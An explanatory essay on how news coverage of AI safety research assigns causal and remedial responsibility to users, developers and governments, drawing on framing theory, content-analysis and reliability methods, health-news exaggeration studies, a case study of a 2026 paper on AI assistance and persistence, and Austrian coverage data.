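# How News Coverage of AI Safety Research Assigns Responsibility to Users, Developers and Governments

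## What it means for a news story to assign responsibility

AI safety research tests whether artificial intelligence systems behave as people need them to, for example whether a chatbot's answers are true or whether a program that writes computer code leaves security holes in it. Few people read the papers, and most who hear of a finding hear of it from the press, after a reporter has chosen an opening sentence, a few quotations and perhaps some advice. Besides reporting how a machine behaved, the story can imply that somebody caused the problem and that somebody should deal with it. It may assign this responsibility to the developer (the company that builds an AI system and decides how it behaves), the user (a person who uses the system but did not build it) or a government, or it may name nobody.

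Some suspect that this coverage tends to assign responsibility to users, and that readers who come to see a faulty chatbot as their own problem to manage will press less for laws that bind developers. The relevant studies disagree. The question is also easy to confuse because "blaming users" can mean several things. A reporter can say that users caused a problem, tell users to protect themselves without accusing them of anything, or build the article around one unlucky user without addressing fault.

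### Frames

Researchers who study the press call this kind of choice "framing". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave a definition that many later studies adopted: a writer frames a subject by selecting parts of it and making them "more salient", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular view of it. A writer can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war, which treated certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels' "atheistic aggression" and recommended American support for the other side.

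Few texts do all four jobs. Entman notes that one sentence may do several of them, that many sentences do none, and that a frame need not include them all. So a reporter can define a problem with an AI system without doing the other three.

Omissions can matter as much as what a story includes. Entman writes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news treated two remedies as open for debate: war soon, or sanctions first and probably war later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, and an option that gets no publicity wins few supporters. The journalism organisation Resolve Philly (2022) has turned the four functions into a checklist for newsrooms. Editors use it to check whether a story hides systemic causes behind personal responsibility, or obscures who is accountable by omitting the cause.

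How a story assigns responsibility does not establish what readers take away from it. Entman states that a frame in a text does not guarantee influence on the audience, since people interpret what they read through ideas they already hold. Readers may notice a passing remark that fits their beliefs and overlook a point the writer emphasizes.

### Cause and remedy

Two of Entman's four functions of framing concern responsibility. A writer assigns causal responsibility by saying who or what caused a problem, and remedial responsibility by saying who should fix or prevent it.

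The political scientist Shanto Iyengar made the same distinction in *How Citizens Think about National Issues* (1989), where he called the remedial kind "responsibility for treatment". He studied American opinion on poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, and found that people generally viewed whoever they thought had caused a problem negatively and whoever they thought could treat it positively. If that carries over to AI, advice to users is much milder than an accusation, and an article that presents a developer as now fixing its chatbot would make the company look rather good.

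The duty to fix something does not always fall on whoever broke it. The philosopher David Miller, whose theory Dzah examines in a thesis at Central European University, gave six grounds for assigning nations a duty to relieve suffering in the world: having caused the harm, moral responsibility, responsibility for outcomes, shared community, having benefited, and having the capacity to help. These grounds fit a faulty chatbot quite well. A user who did nothing to produce a false answer may still be the last person able to catch it. A government that had no part in building the system may be the only body with the power to order a recall. The developer can qualify on several grounds at once, which is why many people find it odd when an article passes over the developer and goes straight to tips for readers.

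### One finding, four sentences

Suppose a university team asks a popular chatbot a few hundred questions about medicines and finds that three in ten answers are wrong. The table below shows four ways to open the news story, all faithful to that invented result. Its right-hand column uses two terms for the level at which a writer places responsibility. Individual-level attribution means naming users, parents or other private individuals as the cause or the remedy, and structural attribution means naming companies, governments, laws or society.

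| Who should act | Opening sentence | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| User | People who ask a chatbot about medicines should check the answer with a pharmacist, because a new study found three in ten answers wrong. | Individual-level |
| Developer | The company behind a popular chatbot should repair it, researchers say, after it got three in ten questions about medicines wrong. | Structural |
| Government | Regulators should test chatbots before the public can ask them about medicines, researchers say, after one got three in ten questions wrong. | Structural |
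| Nobody | A popular chatbot gets three in ten questions about medicines wrong, a new study has found. | None |

A coder, the person who sorts texts for a study of this kind, would record a remedy for the first three of these sentences but not for the last. The coder would not record a cause for any of the four, because they report that the chatbot fails without explaining why.

The sentence aimed at users could instead read, "The company cut its testing short, so people should check the chatbot's answers with a pharmacist." The developer is now the cause of the problem, but the user is still responsible for the remedy. A researcher who counts only blame will classify the article as critical of the company, while one who counts only advice will classify it as placing the burden on the public. Both readings are correct, but if the researchers publish separately, their results will seem to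 conflict.

Arguments about users and developers tend to give too little attention to sentences that name nobody as responsible. Such sentences are common in coverage of other subjects. *Analyzing Media Messages* (Riffe, Lacy and Fico, 2005), a textbook on studying news content, describes Kensicki's research on coverage of pollution, poverty and imprisonment between 1995 and 2000. The coverage seldom identified causes or effects, and it did not often suggest that the problems could be solved. Coverage like this does not shift the burden onto individuals, but it also gives readers no reason to demand anything of a company or a government.

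### Individual cases and individual remedies

Two further distinctions sound like the one between individual-level and structural attribution, and writers often run them all together.

Iyengar (1991), in *Is Anyone Responsible?*, divided television news by form into episodic stories, which present an issue through one person's case or a single event, and thematic stories, which present it as a general condition with trends and background. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017), a guide for people who communicate about social issues, compares two newspaper articles on American health care. The episodic one follows a 22-year-old man from Camden, New Jersey, who went without insurance until his wife found a programme for low-income families. The thematic one reports a plan for New Hampshire's whole health system and describes falling coverage, rising premiums and public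 programmes that pay too little. According to the guide, an episodic story tends to address its readers as consumers who need better information, whereas a thematic story addresses them as citizens who might want better policy.

An episodic story about the chatbot would follow a woman who took the wrong dose after asking it a question. A thematic story would compare error rates across chatbots and explain what testing the law requires. Iyengar's experiments, as summarised by Springer and Harwood (2023), suggest that episodic reports on poverty made people more likely to blame the poor. However, a story's form does not determine whom its writer blames. If the woman sues the developer and the reporter builds the article around her lawsuit, the story is entirely episodic, but its attribution is structural.

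The other distinction concerns how a remedy works. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) separates an i-frame, which looks at individuals' thoughts and behaviour, from an s-frame, which looks at the system of rules, norms and institutions in which individuals act. "Frame" here means a way of seeing a policy problem, so it can exist without any news text. An i-frame measure leaves the rules roughly as they are and helps fallible people do better within them. The paper's example is a talk in which David Cameron, the year before he became British prime minister, argued that the best way to cut someone's electricity use is to show them their own spending next to their neighbours'. The s-frame alternatives are energy taxes and efficiency standards. Chater and Loewenstein suspect that measures like Cameron's draw support away from these alternatives, an effect known as crowding-out.

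They also concede that the two approaches can be combined and that the line between them is not always clear. Campaigns against smoking, for example, have used gruesome labels on cigarette packets alongside tobacco taxes and smoking bans.

Warning labels are hard to classify in AI coverage too. Suppose a reporter quotes an expert who wants a law requiring developers to print "this answer may be wrong" under every reply. A coder who asks who must act will record a structural attribution, because the government has to pass the law and the developer has to comply. But the label only works if the user reads it and checks the answer, so the remedy is largely individual under Chater and Loewenstein's distinction. Calls for lessons in how to use chatbots raise the same difficulty. Any figure for how much coverage puts the burden on users will depend on how the researcher classifies such proposals.

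### How researchers count responsibility

Most of what we know about the press in this area comes from content analysis, in which coders sort texts by fixed rules and count the results. According to Riffe and colleagues, researchers usually draw a representative sample, write rules for each category, train coders to apply them, and check that the coders agree before looking for patterns.

*Covering Technology Risks and Responsibility* (Brantner and Saurwein, 2021) defines a responsibility claim as any single statement that holds someone responsible for a problem or its solution, or that calls on someone to act. Brantner and Saurwein searched an archive of Austrian news for the German words for automation, robots, algorithms and artificial intelligence, and found 45,034 articles from 1991 to 2018. They drew a random sample of 1,500, of which 1,176 were about the subject. A project assistant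 then looked for responsibility claims and sorted whoever each claim addressed into one of seven groups: politics, the judiciary, industry, science and education, the media, society, and individuals (including users and parents).

Applied to the invented sentences, this rule would assign the pharmacist advice to "individuals", the call for repairs to "industry" and the call for testing to "politics". The bare report of errors would yield no responsibility claim but would be listed separately as a risk. The sentence about the company that cut its testing short would yield one claim for industry and one for individuals, but the tally by group would not show which group was blamed and which was given the work. This limit comes from the design of the rule and would remain however carefully the assistant applied it.

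Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, recommend coding Entman's four elements separately and using a computer to find which ones occur together. They argue that a whole frame is too abstract to code reliably, and that coders with a frame in mind may force articles to fit it. They tried the method on 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology, but the older data they reused had no entry for remedies. They substituted approval or disapproval of biotechnology, which roughly indicates whether it should continue but not who should act.

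Counts of this kind are worth little if another coder would have produced different ones. Intercoder agreement measures how far independent coders sort the same texts alike. The obvious measure is the percentage of articles on which they agree, and it can mislead badly when a category is rare. Say two coders each read 100 articles and each marks ten as blaming users, but only five of those are the same articles. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent, although they would have agreed on about 82 by marking ten at random. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend Krippendorff's alpha instead:

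alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and codes that bear no relation to the texts give 0. The two coders above score about 0.45. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people read 40 newspaper articles and judged how competitive a political candidate looked. Their agreement was 0.76, which Hayes and Krippendorff call modest. Brantner and Saurwein report values between 0.85 and 1, from 60 articles that the first author coded a second time. They chose those articles partly to include more claims about risk and responsibility, which was sensible because such claims are rare.

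Coders reach high agreement most easily on what a text states outright. WAC Clearinghouse's student guide *Content Analysis* warns that coding implied meanings relies on somewhat subjective judgement. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Media coverage of risks and responsibility in the automation debate* (2022), which describes the project behind Brantner and Saurwein's study, reports that news articles often leave parts of a responsibility relation unstated, such as the norm that applies. It recommends close qualitative reading for those parts.

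A count of explicit claims will miss responsibility that a story only implies. "Millions of people ask the chatbot about medicines anyway" assigns no duty to anybody, but many readers will hear a reproach. "The company declined to comment" contains no accusation, but it still suggests that the company has something to answer for. These omissions may not affect users and companies equally. Advice to users is usually a plain instruction, which a coder can hardly overlook, while criticism of a company may be implied. If so, explicit counts would exaggerate the share of responsibility assigned to users. Entman also objected that researchers who simply count messages give a claim in the headline the same weight as one in the last paragraph.

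### Three separate questions

In *News framing*, the communication scholar Claes de Vreese distinguishes three stages: the making of frames, their encounter with an audience, and their consequences for individuals and society. Each stage raises a separate question about coverage of AI safety research, and each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Researchers can use content analysis to measure what the press writes, within the limits of their coding rules. Counting articles cannot show who readers think is at fault or who they think should act, so researchers have to ask people, preferably after giving different people different versions of the same story. The record of bills, hearings and enforcement shows what policymakers do, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret because lobbying, elections and accidents influence policymakers at the same time as the news.

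## From research paper to press release to headline

Most findings reach the public through three texts: the researchers' paper, a press release that their university's or journal's press office writes to interest reporters, and the reporters' articles. At each step, a writer can add a remedy, leave one out, or assign it to somebody else. To find out where these changes happen, a researcher has to compare all three texts for the same finding.

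The large-scale studies that trace findings from research paper to press release to headline cover health news, not AI. They are still the best place to start, because health findings, like findings about chatbots, often concern something readers do every day and could do differently.

### Advice that the paper did not give

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) covers 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 about published research relevant to human health. It compares each release with the original paper and any print or online coverage in the national press, 668 stories in all. Each release led to between zero and ten stories. A second coder repeated about a quarter of the work, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

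The coders recorded the strongest piece of advice in each text on a scale with four levels:

- no advice
- implicit advice, such as a remark that exercising with a friend makes a child more likely to keep fit
- explicit advice to somebody other than the public, such as a call for clinics to adopt a blood-oxygen test as routine
- explicit advice to the public, such as telling people to give thirsty children water

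Sumner and colleagues counted advice as exaggerated when a press release or news story scored higher on this scale than the paper did. The coders did not judge whether the advice was sound, so a newspaper that sensibly told its readers to see a doctor would still count as exaggerating if the research paper had not given that advice.

The top two levels correspond fairly well to the difference between structural and individual remedies. Advice that clinics should adopt a test makes a health service responsible for acting, while advice to drink water makes the reader responsible. A reporter who moves from the third level to the fourth therefore shifts the remedy from an institution to a private person, which is the shift that worries critics of AI coverage. The published percentages don't separate this shift from other upward steps, such as one from no advice to implied advice.

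The analysis of advice covered only the 213 of 462 releases for which the paper, the release or the news contained advice. In 85 of these, the release contained stronger advice than the paper. That is 40% of the releases analysed and about 18% of all 462.

The comparison with the news covers the 116 of these releases that received coverage and their 360 stories. When a release exaggerated the advice, 58% of the stories about it did too, compared with 17% when the release did not. The odds, meaning the ratio of stories with exaggerated advice to stories without it, were 6.5 times as high after an exaggerated release (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 12).

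The pattern was even stronger for two other kinds of exaggeration: writing that A causes B when the study had found only that they occur together, and writing about people when the study was on animals or cells.

The study by Sumner and colleagues cannot establish that press officers mislead reporters, though its findings seem to suggest it. If a paper finds that children who look at screens late in the evening sleep badly, the advice to parents is obvious, so a press officer and a reporter who never opened the release may both write it down. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but answer that other research points to releases as the main source of science news, and that the quotations and facts in the news stories they studied fit this view. A scientist who likes giving advice might also put it in the release and then repeat it to reporters on the telephone, in which case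 the release would predict the story without having caused it.

### A replication and a trial

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text. The results for causal claims and animal research replicated well, but the result for advice did not replicate.

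| What the writer exaggerated | 2011: stories after an exaggerated release | 2011: stories after other releases | 2014–15: stories after an exaggerated release | 2014–15: stories after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Relevance of animal or cell research to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

In the later sample, stories were slightly more likely to exaggerate advice when the release had not done so, though the difference could be due to chance. The analysis covered only 70 releases and 248 stories, so the estimate is very imprecise. The coders had also dropped the "implicit advice" level, which makes the two rows of percentages less comparable than they look.

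Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition of exaggeration is at fault. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of some disease, a careful reporter may add that readers should not eat too much of it. The coding rule counts this as exaggeration, just as it would count telling everyone to eat more chocolate. Some press officers and reporters told the team that they sometimes had a duty to add such advice.

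However one judges the advice, though, the 60% is relevant to who gets the burden. In most of the stories that followed a release with no added advice, the advice to act still went beyond the paper. Somebody other than the press officer must have supplied it, whether the reporter, an outside expert or the scientist in an interview, so a study of releases alone would miss it.

To test whether releases actually influence the news, somebody has to change the releases. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, persuaded nine British press offices to send them releases shortly before publication, and assigned 312 of them at random to four groups:

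- For one group, the researchers suggested rewording the headline and main claims so that they matched the evidence. An experiment could carry a plain statement of cause, such as "drinking wine increases cancer risk", while an observational study had to carry "may" or "might".
- For another group, they suggested a sentence explaining whether a study of this design could show cause and effect.
- A third group received both suggestions.
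- The control group received a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could accept, edit or refuse. The team then coded 2,257 news items without knowing which group each release came from.

Adams and colleagues found only small effects when they compared the groups as randomised. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had suggested better wording and in 52% where they had not. The differences for the stories' main claims (62% against 60%) and for caveats about cause (15% against 10%) could have been due to chance.

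One reason is that the groups ended up with rather similar releases. Many releases in the control group were already cautious, and the press offices refused 24 of the 59 rewordings and 45 of the 111 extra sentences. So the researchers also sorted the releases by their final content. In that analysis, headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-aligned release and 32% after a badly aligned one. Caveats about cause appeared in 20% of news items when the release had one and in none when it did not.

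This second comparison was not randomised, and press offices that accept a caveat may differ from those that refuse. Even so, the gap between 20% and zero is hard to explain if the release made no difference. Cautious releases also received about as much coverage as the others, so press officers who fear that a caveat will lose them a story probably worry too much. Press offices may also have started to change on their own. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found fewer overstated causal claims in releases after the 2014 study, although many other things changed in those years.

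The trial's results make it likely that some wording passes from press release to headline, but they don't show whether recommendations do, because the trial did not alter the advice in the releases. The failed replication is another reason not to assume so. Researchers could test this directly for AI by taking press releases about faulty chatbots, ending half with a demand on the developer and half with a tip for users, and counting how often each remedy reached the news.

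### Findings that could count against either side

Some AI studies leave the choice of remedy unusually open. In one, posted as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some had a chatbot to help, and the rest used any source they liked. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the other group.

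A reporter could write that the public does not know how to use a good tool, or that developers have released a tool that fails when the public uses it. The conversations gave some support to both accounts, since people left out details and the chatbots mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Bean and colleagues recommended testing such systems with real users before deployment, which is work for developers and regulators. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how much current models know. Even with a better model, people may still have trouble getting at what it knows.

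*News Integrity in AI Assistants* was published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters asked four AI assistants questions about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources. Users could hardly be at fault for getting a wrong answer to an ordinary question, but the broadcasters still recommended teaching the public to be more critical of what assistants tell them. They also wanted developers to improve the answers and regulators to enforce existing laws. A reporter could faithfully quote any of these as "what the researchers recommend". The researchers also had a stake in the result, because they were news organisations reporting on products that reuse their journalism.

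### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Readers can follow a third study much more closely, from the paper to a university's headline and on to several articles. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when people have a chatbot's help and then lose it. They ran three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States, recruited online.

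In the first experiment, participants had 15 fraction problems to solve. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and participants could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

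The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table shows results for the last three problems, after the researchers excluded participants who failed basic checks.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI |
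|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers, so weaker participants were more likely to stay in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without help. The gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people do worse after losing the chatbot is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that they give up more easily comes mainly from the first and third experiments.

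At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. About 61% said they had mostly got answers from it, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% had not used it. The people who mostly got answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%.

Participants chose whether to ask the chatbot for hints or answers, and Liu and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are not necessarily causal. The results are therefore weak grounds for advising people to ask for hints. The people who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the problems, well above the control group. Access to a chatbot they didn't use is unlikely to have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the short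 test beforehand had not shown a clear difference.

Liu and colleagues quite explicitly make developers responsible for building systems that protect people's long-term abilities. They describe current AI systems as short-sighted collaborators, built to give instant and complete answers, and point out that a good mentor sometimes declines to help. They say that limiting time spent with AI, or using "Socratic" chatbots that lead people towards an answer with questions, would probably help only "at the margins", and they call such measures "band-aids". They mention policy implications but propose no law.

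Like a warning label, the Socratic chatbot is hard to classify, because Liu and colleagues list it among "user-facing" measures but a developer would have to build it. Later in the paper, they call it an open question worth pursuing.

The AI sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and participants attempted the final problems immediately afterwards. The paper also acknowledges that the experiments do not show whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use.

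### The press release from Berkeley

In October 2026, when the team presented a peer-reviewed version of the paper at a conference, the University of California, Berkeley put out a press release headlined "Using AI for just 10 minutes erodes your ability to persist at hard things". The biologist Carl Bergstrom criticised it on the social network Bluesky, and *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* (Cutts, 2026) described the dispute that followed.

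As Cutts explains the complaint, the headline suggests that ten minutes with a chatbot does lasting damage, but the experiments only showed that people gave up sooner on some test questions just after losing the chatbot, when wrong answers had no consequences. Bergstrom compared it to asking people to dig holes, giving some of them shovels and others trowels, and taking the shovels away halfway through. The people who lose their shovels may be fed up without having become worse at digging.

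The improved fractions experiment addresses only part of this. The control group's sidebar also vanished before the last three problems, so a sudden change on the screen cannot explain the difference in results. But that sidebar was of little use because it contained only solutions the participants had already seen, whereas the other group lost a machine that did the work for them. Bergstrom's comparison still applies to this difference in what the groups lost.

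The headline also shows a limit of the health research. Adams and colleagues would have accepted the verb "erodes", which states a cause, because the study was a randomised experiment. The problem is what readers will assume about how long the effect lasts and how far it extends, which a scale for causal wording does not measure.

The headline also changes the apparent cause. Liu and colleagues blame the way developers have designed AI systems, but in the headline the harm comes from "using AI", and the ability at risk is "your" own. Although the headline doesn't accuse users or recommend anything, a reader who sees only those words learns about a risk in their own behaviour and nothing about a design choice that a company could reverse.

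### The remedy in the news

Coverage came in two waves, one after the preprint appeared in April 2026 and another after the conference in October. The articles here came from a web search for the study. They are not a systematic sample, so they illustrate what can happen to a remedy but not how often it happens.

Several headlines made stronger claims than Berkeley's. For Euronews, Desmarais (2026) reported damage "in just 10 minutes" under the headline *Using AI for basic tasks damages a person's intellect*. Engadget's *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains* added that losing the tools led to "burnout", which the experiments did not measure. In May, Carnegie Mellon University, where Liu is a doctoral student, circulated *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* (Cramer, 2026), although the researchers had counted solved and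 skipped problems without examining anyone's brain.

These articles appeared months before the Berkeley release, so the release cannot have caused their headlines. The ten-minute figure was in the paper's abstract, and the press officer and the reporters may each have picked out the same striking detail. Sumner and colleagues could not rule out this alternative explanation for health news.

Other articles gave the remedy more space. The news site The Decoder covered the researchers' views on measures users could take. The British newspaper The Independent interviewed Liu, and the aggregator Newswav reposted its article. In China, *Science and Technology Daily* (科技日报) ran *用10分钟AI，人类专注力就打折* (2026), whose title means roughly "Ten minutes of AI and human concentration takes a cut". The table compares where each article placed the remedy.

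| Text | Who should act |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (the paper) | Developers; measures aimed at users are "band-aids" |
| Desmarais (Euronews) | Developers |
| The Decoder | Not users alone; their fixes are "band-aids" |
| Newswav (The Independent) | People who design AI tools and people who use them |
| 科技日报 (*Science and Technology Daily*) | Developers, public authorities and users |
| Engadget | Nobody |

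None of these articles made users solely responsible for the remedy. Desmarais wrote the most alarming headline of the group, but the only remedy in her article is that AI should be built with long-term goals in mind and should withhold help when appropriate. Anyone who judged the article by its headline would probably misclassify it. Conversely, an article with a calm headline may give users a list of tips.

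Engadget did not report the paper's recommendation. It did mention the "tiny bright spot" that people who used the chatbot for hints coped better once it was gone. A reader could still conclude from this that it is sensible to use chatbots differently, but the researchers had not randomised participants in that part of the study.

The article in *Science and Technology Daily* was the broadest. Its reporter passed on the researchers' wish for chatbots that behave like tutors, then added material on government action: the European Union's AI Act treats some educational uses as high-risk, more than half of American states had issued guidance for public schools by mid-2025, and under Chinese guidelines from May 2025, pupils should not hand in AI-generated text as their own work. The article therefore included more structural remedies than the research paper did, yet it ends with the claim that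 the way people use the technology decides whether it does good or harm. Labelling the whole article "structural" or "individual" would miss part of its content.

A subheading can also shift the emphasis. The headline of Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes*, from late October, is about AI assistance eroding "your motivation", but the subheading specifies that the people who gave up were those who had used AI to get answers. This description is more careful than Engadget's, and it attributes the problem to a particular way of using the chatbot.

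### What the researchers contribute

In reply to Bergstrom's criticism, co-author Rachit Dubey said that press coverage implying ten minutes of AI use will erode thinking was "really misrepresenting our study". He added that the authors never advocated such language and were not to blame for what the press wrote. Bergstrom strongly disagreed. He argued that scientists have a duty to check press releases about their work because university press offices let them do so, even though they cannot rewrite a story in the *New York Times*. Cutts, who calls press releases advertisements that institutions write to attract the media, agrees that scientists have considerable control over them.

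The paper weakens Dubey's defence. Liu and colleagues write that AI assistance "erodes precisely these capacities", meaning the ability to regulate effort and persist through difficulty. They stress in the abstract that the effects appear after about ten minutes, and they compare the long-term danger to a frog that does not notice the water heating up. They also warn of "a generation of learners" who have lost the disposition to struggle without technology. They make the long-term claims conditional, and headline writers mostly dropped the condition, but the word "erodes", the ten-minute figure and the frog comparison all came from the paper. Dubey had also warned, in comments to the news site Futurism, of a coming generation who would not know what they were capable of.

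Sumner and colleagues similarly hold health researchers mostly responsible for exaggeration in press releases, because scientists usually work on a release with the press officer and approve it before it goes out. Sumner and colleagues also blame competition between universities and the pressure on reporters to write more in less time.

Some AI researchers also accuse their colleagues of hype. Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick interviewed 18 researchers in Britain and Canada in 2019 for *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* (2020), and 13 brought up exaggeration in public accounts of AI. One blamed computer scientists for telling doctors that machines would replace them. Another suspected that people label their work "AI" because it attracts money. The interviewees were volunteers and were discussing hype rather than who should fix a faulty system, so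 the interviews are only indirect evidence on responsibility.

In the paper, Liu and her co-authors dismissed measures aimed at users as band-aids. But she told The Independent that the findings were no reason to avoid AI but "a reason to design and use these tools carefully". She also asked for more thought about how and when people use AI assistance, particularly for learning. These comments are milder than the paper, and it was Liu, not the reporter, who gave users a share of the work that the paper had assigned almost entirely to developers.

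It is reasonable to tell a newspaper this, because people who read about a risk want to know what to do right away, and redesigning chatbots takes longer. Still, what researchers say in interviews can reach readers almost word for word. Liu explained the value of "productive struggle" in nearly identical sentences to The Independent in April and Live Science in October, and both printed them.

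## Whom general coverage of AI holds responsible

Half a dozen articles about one experiment are too few to judge the press in general. Several research teams have studied much larger samples of AI coverage, but most counted topics, tone or risks, and very few recorded who was expected to answer for a problem or fix it. Brantner and Saurwein's study of Austrian news is the most detailed of those that did, and users rank far down its list of those held responsible.

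### Austrian news from 1991 to 2018

Of the 1,176 articles that the project assistant coded, 161 (13.7%) contained responsibility claims, 296 in total. Speakers addressed 44.6% of the claims to industry, 23.3% to politics, 14.5% to society and 6.8% to individuals. Most of the rest went to science and education.

The articles therefore contained more than six times as many claims about industry's responsibility as about individuals', which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the press puts the burden on users. But the sample is a poor match for today's coverage of chatbots. More than half of the articles were mainly about robots, and newspapers have no need to tell readers to be careful with, for example, a welding robot. Only 177 articles were mainly about AI, and about 32 of those contained a claim about responsibility. The sample also ends in 2018, four years before OpenAI released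 ChatGPT.

The articles about algorithms may be a better guide, since most people deal with algorithms directly through search engines and social networks. About 35% of these articles contained a responsibility claim, compared with 18% of those about AI and 7% of those about robots. But Brantner and Saurwein do not report separately for each technology who was held responsible, so it is unclear whether the articles about algorithms also held users responsible more often.

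The "industry" category also covers more than AI developers. It includes social media companies and makers of self-driving cars, as well as manufacturers that only run automated production lines. One of the risks on Brantner and Saurwein's list, with 63 mentions, is that companies and economic policy will adapt too slowly. A call for Austrian firms to automate before their competitors do would presumably count as a claim on industry, although it isn't about making systems safer. So developers received at most 44.6% of the claims, and probably a good deal less.

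"Society" is an even looser category. One of Brantner and Saurwein's examples is a history professor who wanted society to think about how people could live with robots and AI ethically and humanely. This counts as a structural attribution by the usual definition, but it contains no specific demand of any company or government, and a reader could reasonably take it as addressed to everyone. Moving all 43 claims about society into the "individuals" column would raise that column's share from 6.8% to 21%, which is surely too high, because "society" also includes campaign groups and other organisations. Individuals would still receive fewer claims than politics and far fewer than industry.

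Other columns also include some remedies that depend on users. A communication scholar's call for journalists to teach people how social networks choose what to show them counts as a claim about the media, although, like a warning label, it only works if readers act on it. The list of risks similarly groups users who know too little about the technology with schools that have not caught up with it, for a total of 46 mentions. These cases make the figure for individuals somewhat too low, but it would take many of them to change the ranking.

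### Who pointed at whom

Brantner and Saurwein also recorded who made each claim. The table gives the number of claims by speaker and addressee, with the smaller groups of addressees combined.

| Speaker | Industry | Politics | Society | Individuals | Others | All claims | Share aimed at individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 66 | 15 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 96 | 7% |
| Scientists and educators | 21 | 25 | 22 | 6 | 17 | 91 | 7% |
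| Journalists | 27 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 63 | 6% |
| Civil society | 9 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 26 | 12% |
| Politicians | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 | 0% |
| Private individuals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| All speakers | 132 | 69 | 43 | 20 | 32 | 296 | 7% |

Industry speakers (7 of 96), scientists (6 of 91) and journalists (4 of 63) held individuals responsible at almost the same rate. People who suspect that the press shifts responsibility onto users tend to blame either companies or reporters. Some think that companies start it by telling reporters that people should use their products sensibly, and Brantner and Saurwein note that some companies do respond to failures by citing users' own responsibility. Others think that reporters add the burden themselves to give readers something useful. If either group were the main source, it should have held individuals responsible more often than the other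 speakers did.

This near-equality is weak evidence because it rests on only 17 claims from 28 years of news. Four more claims from journalists would have doubled their rate. A rough 95% confidence interval for journalists runs from 2% to 15%. We can therefore be fairly confident that Austrian reporters did not routinely hold users responsible, but they may have done so somewhat more or less often than companies did.

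The table also covers only what was published. If a company told reporters that customers should take care and the reporters left that out, the table would not show it. The counts combine blame with advice. In one article, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier held users responsible for letting internet companies turn them into a product. A tip about privacy settings would have counted in the same column.

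The speakers differed much more in how readily they called on industry to act. Journalists speaking in their own voice addressed 43% of their claims to industry, while scientists addressed 23% of theirs to it and divided most of the rest between politics and society.

Much of industry's lead also comes from claims made by industry speakers. They made half of the 132 claims addressed to industry, and in 37 of these they were talking about their own responsibility. Without industry speakers' claims, 200 claims remain, of which 33% are addressed to industry, 27% to politics, 19% to society and 6.5% to individuals. Industry's lead over politics shrinks from 21 percentage points to 6, but the share addressed to individuals hardly changes.

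It is debatable whether a company's claim about itself should count as holding it responsible. A carmaker that promises to make its self-driving cars safe has publicly accepted a duty, and people can hold it to the promise later. But the company chose the duty and the wording, and readers may conclude that it is handling the problem well. Iyengar found that people think well of whoever they believe can treat a problem, so a company's claim about itself may affect readers quite differently from the same claim by a regulator.

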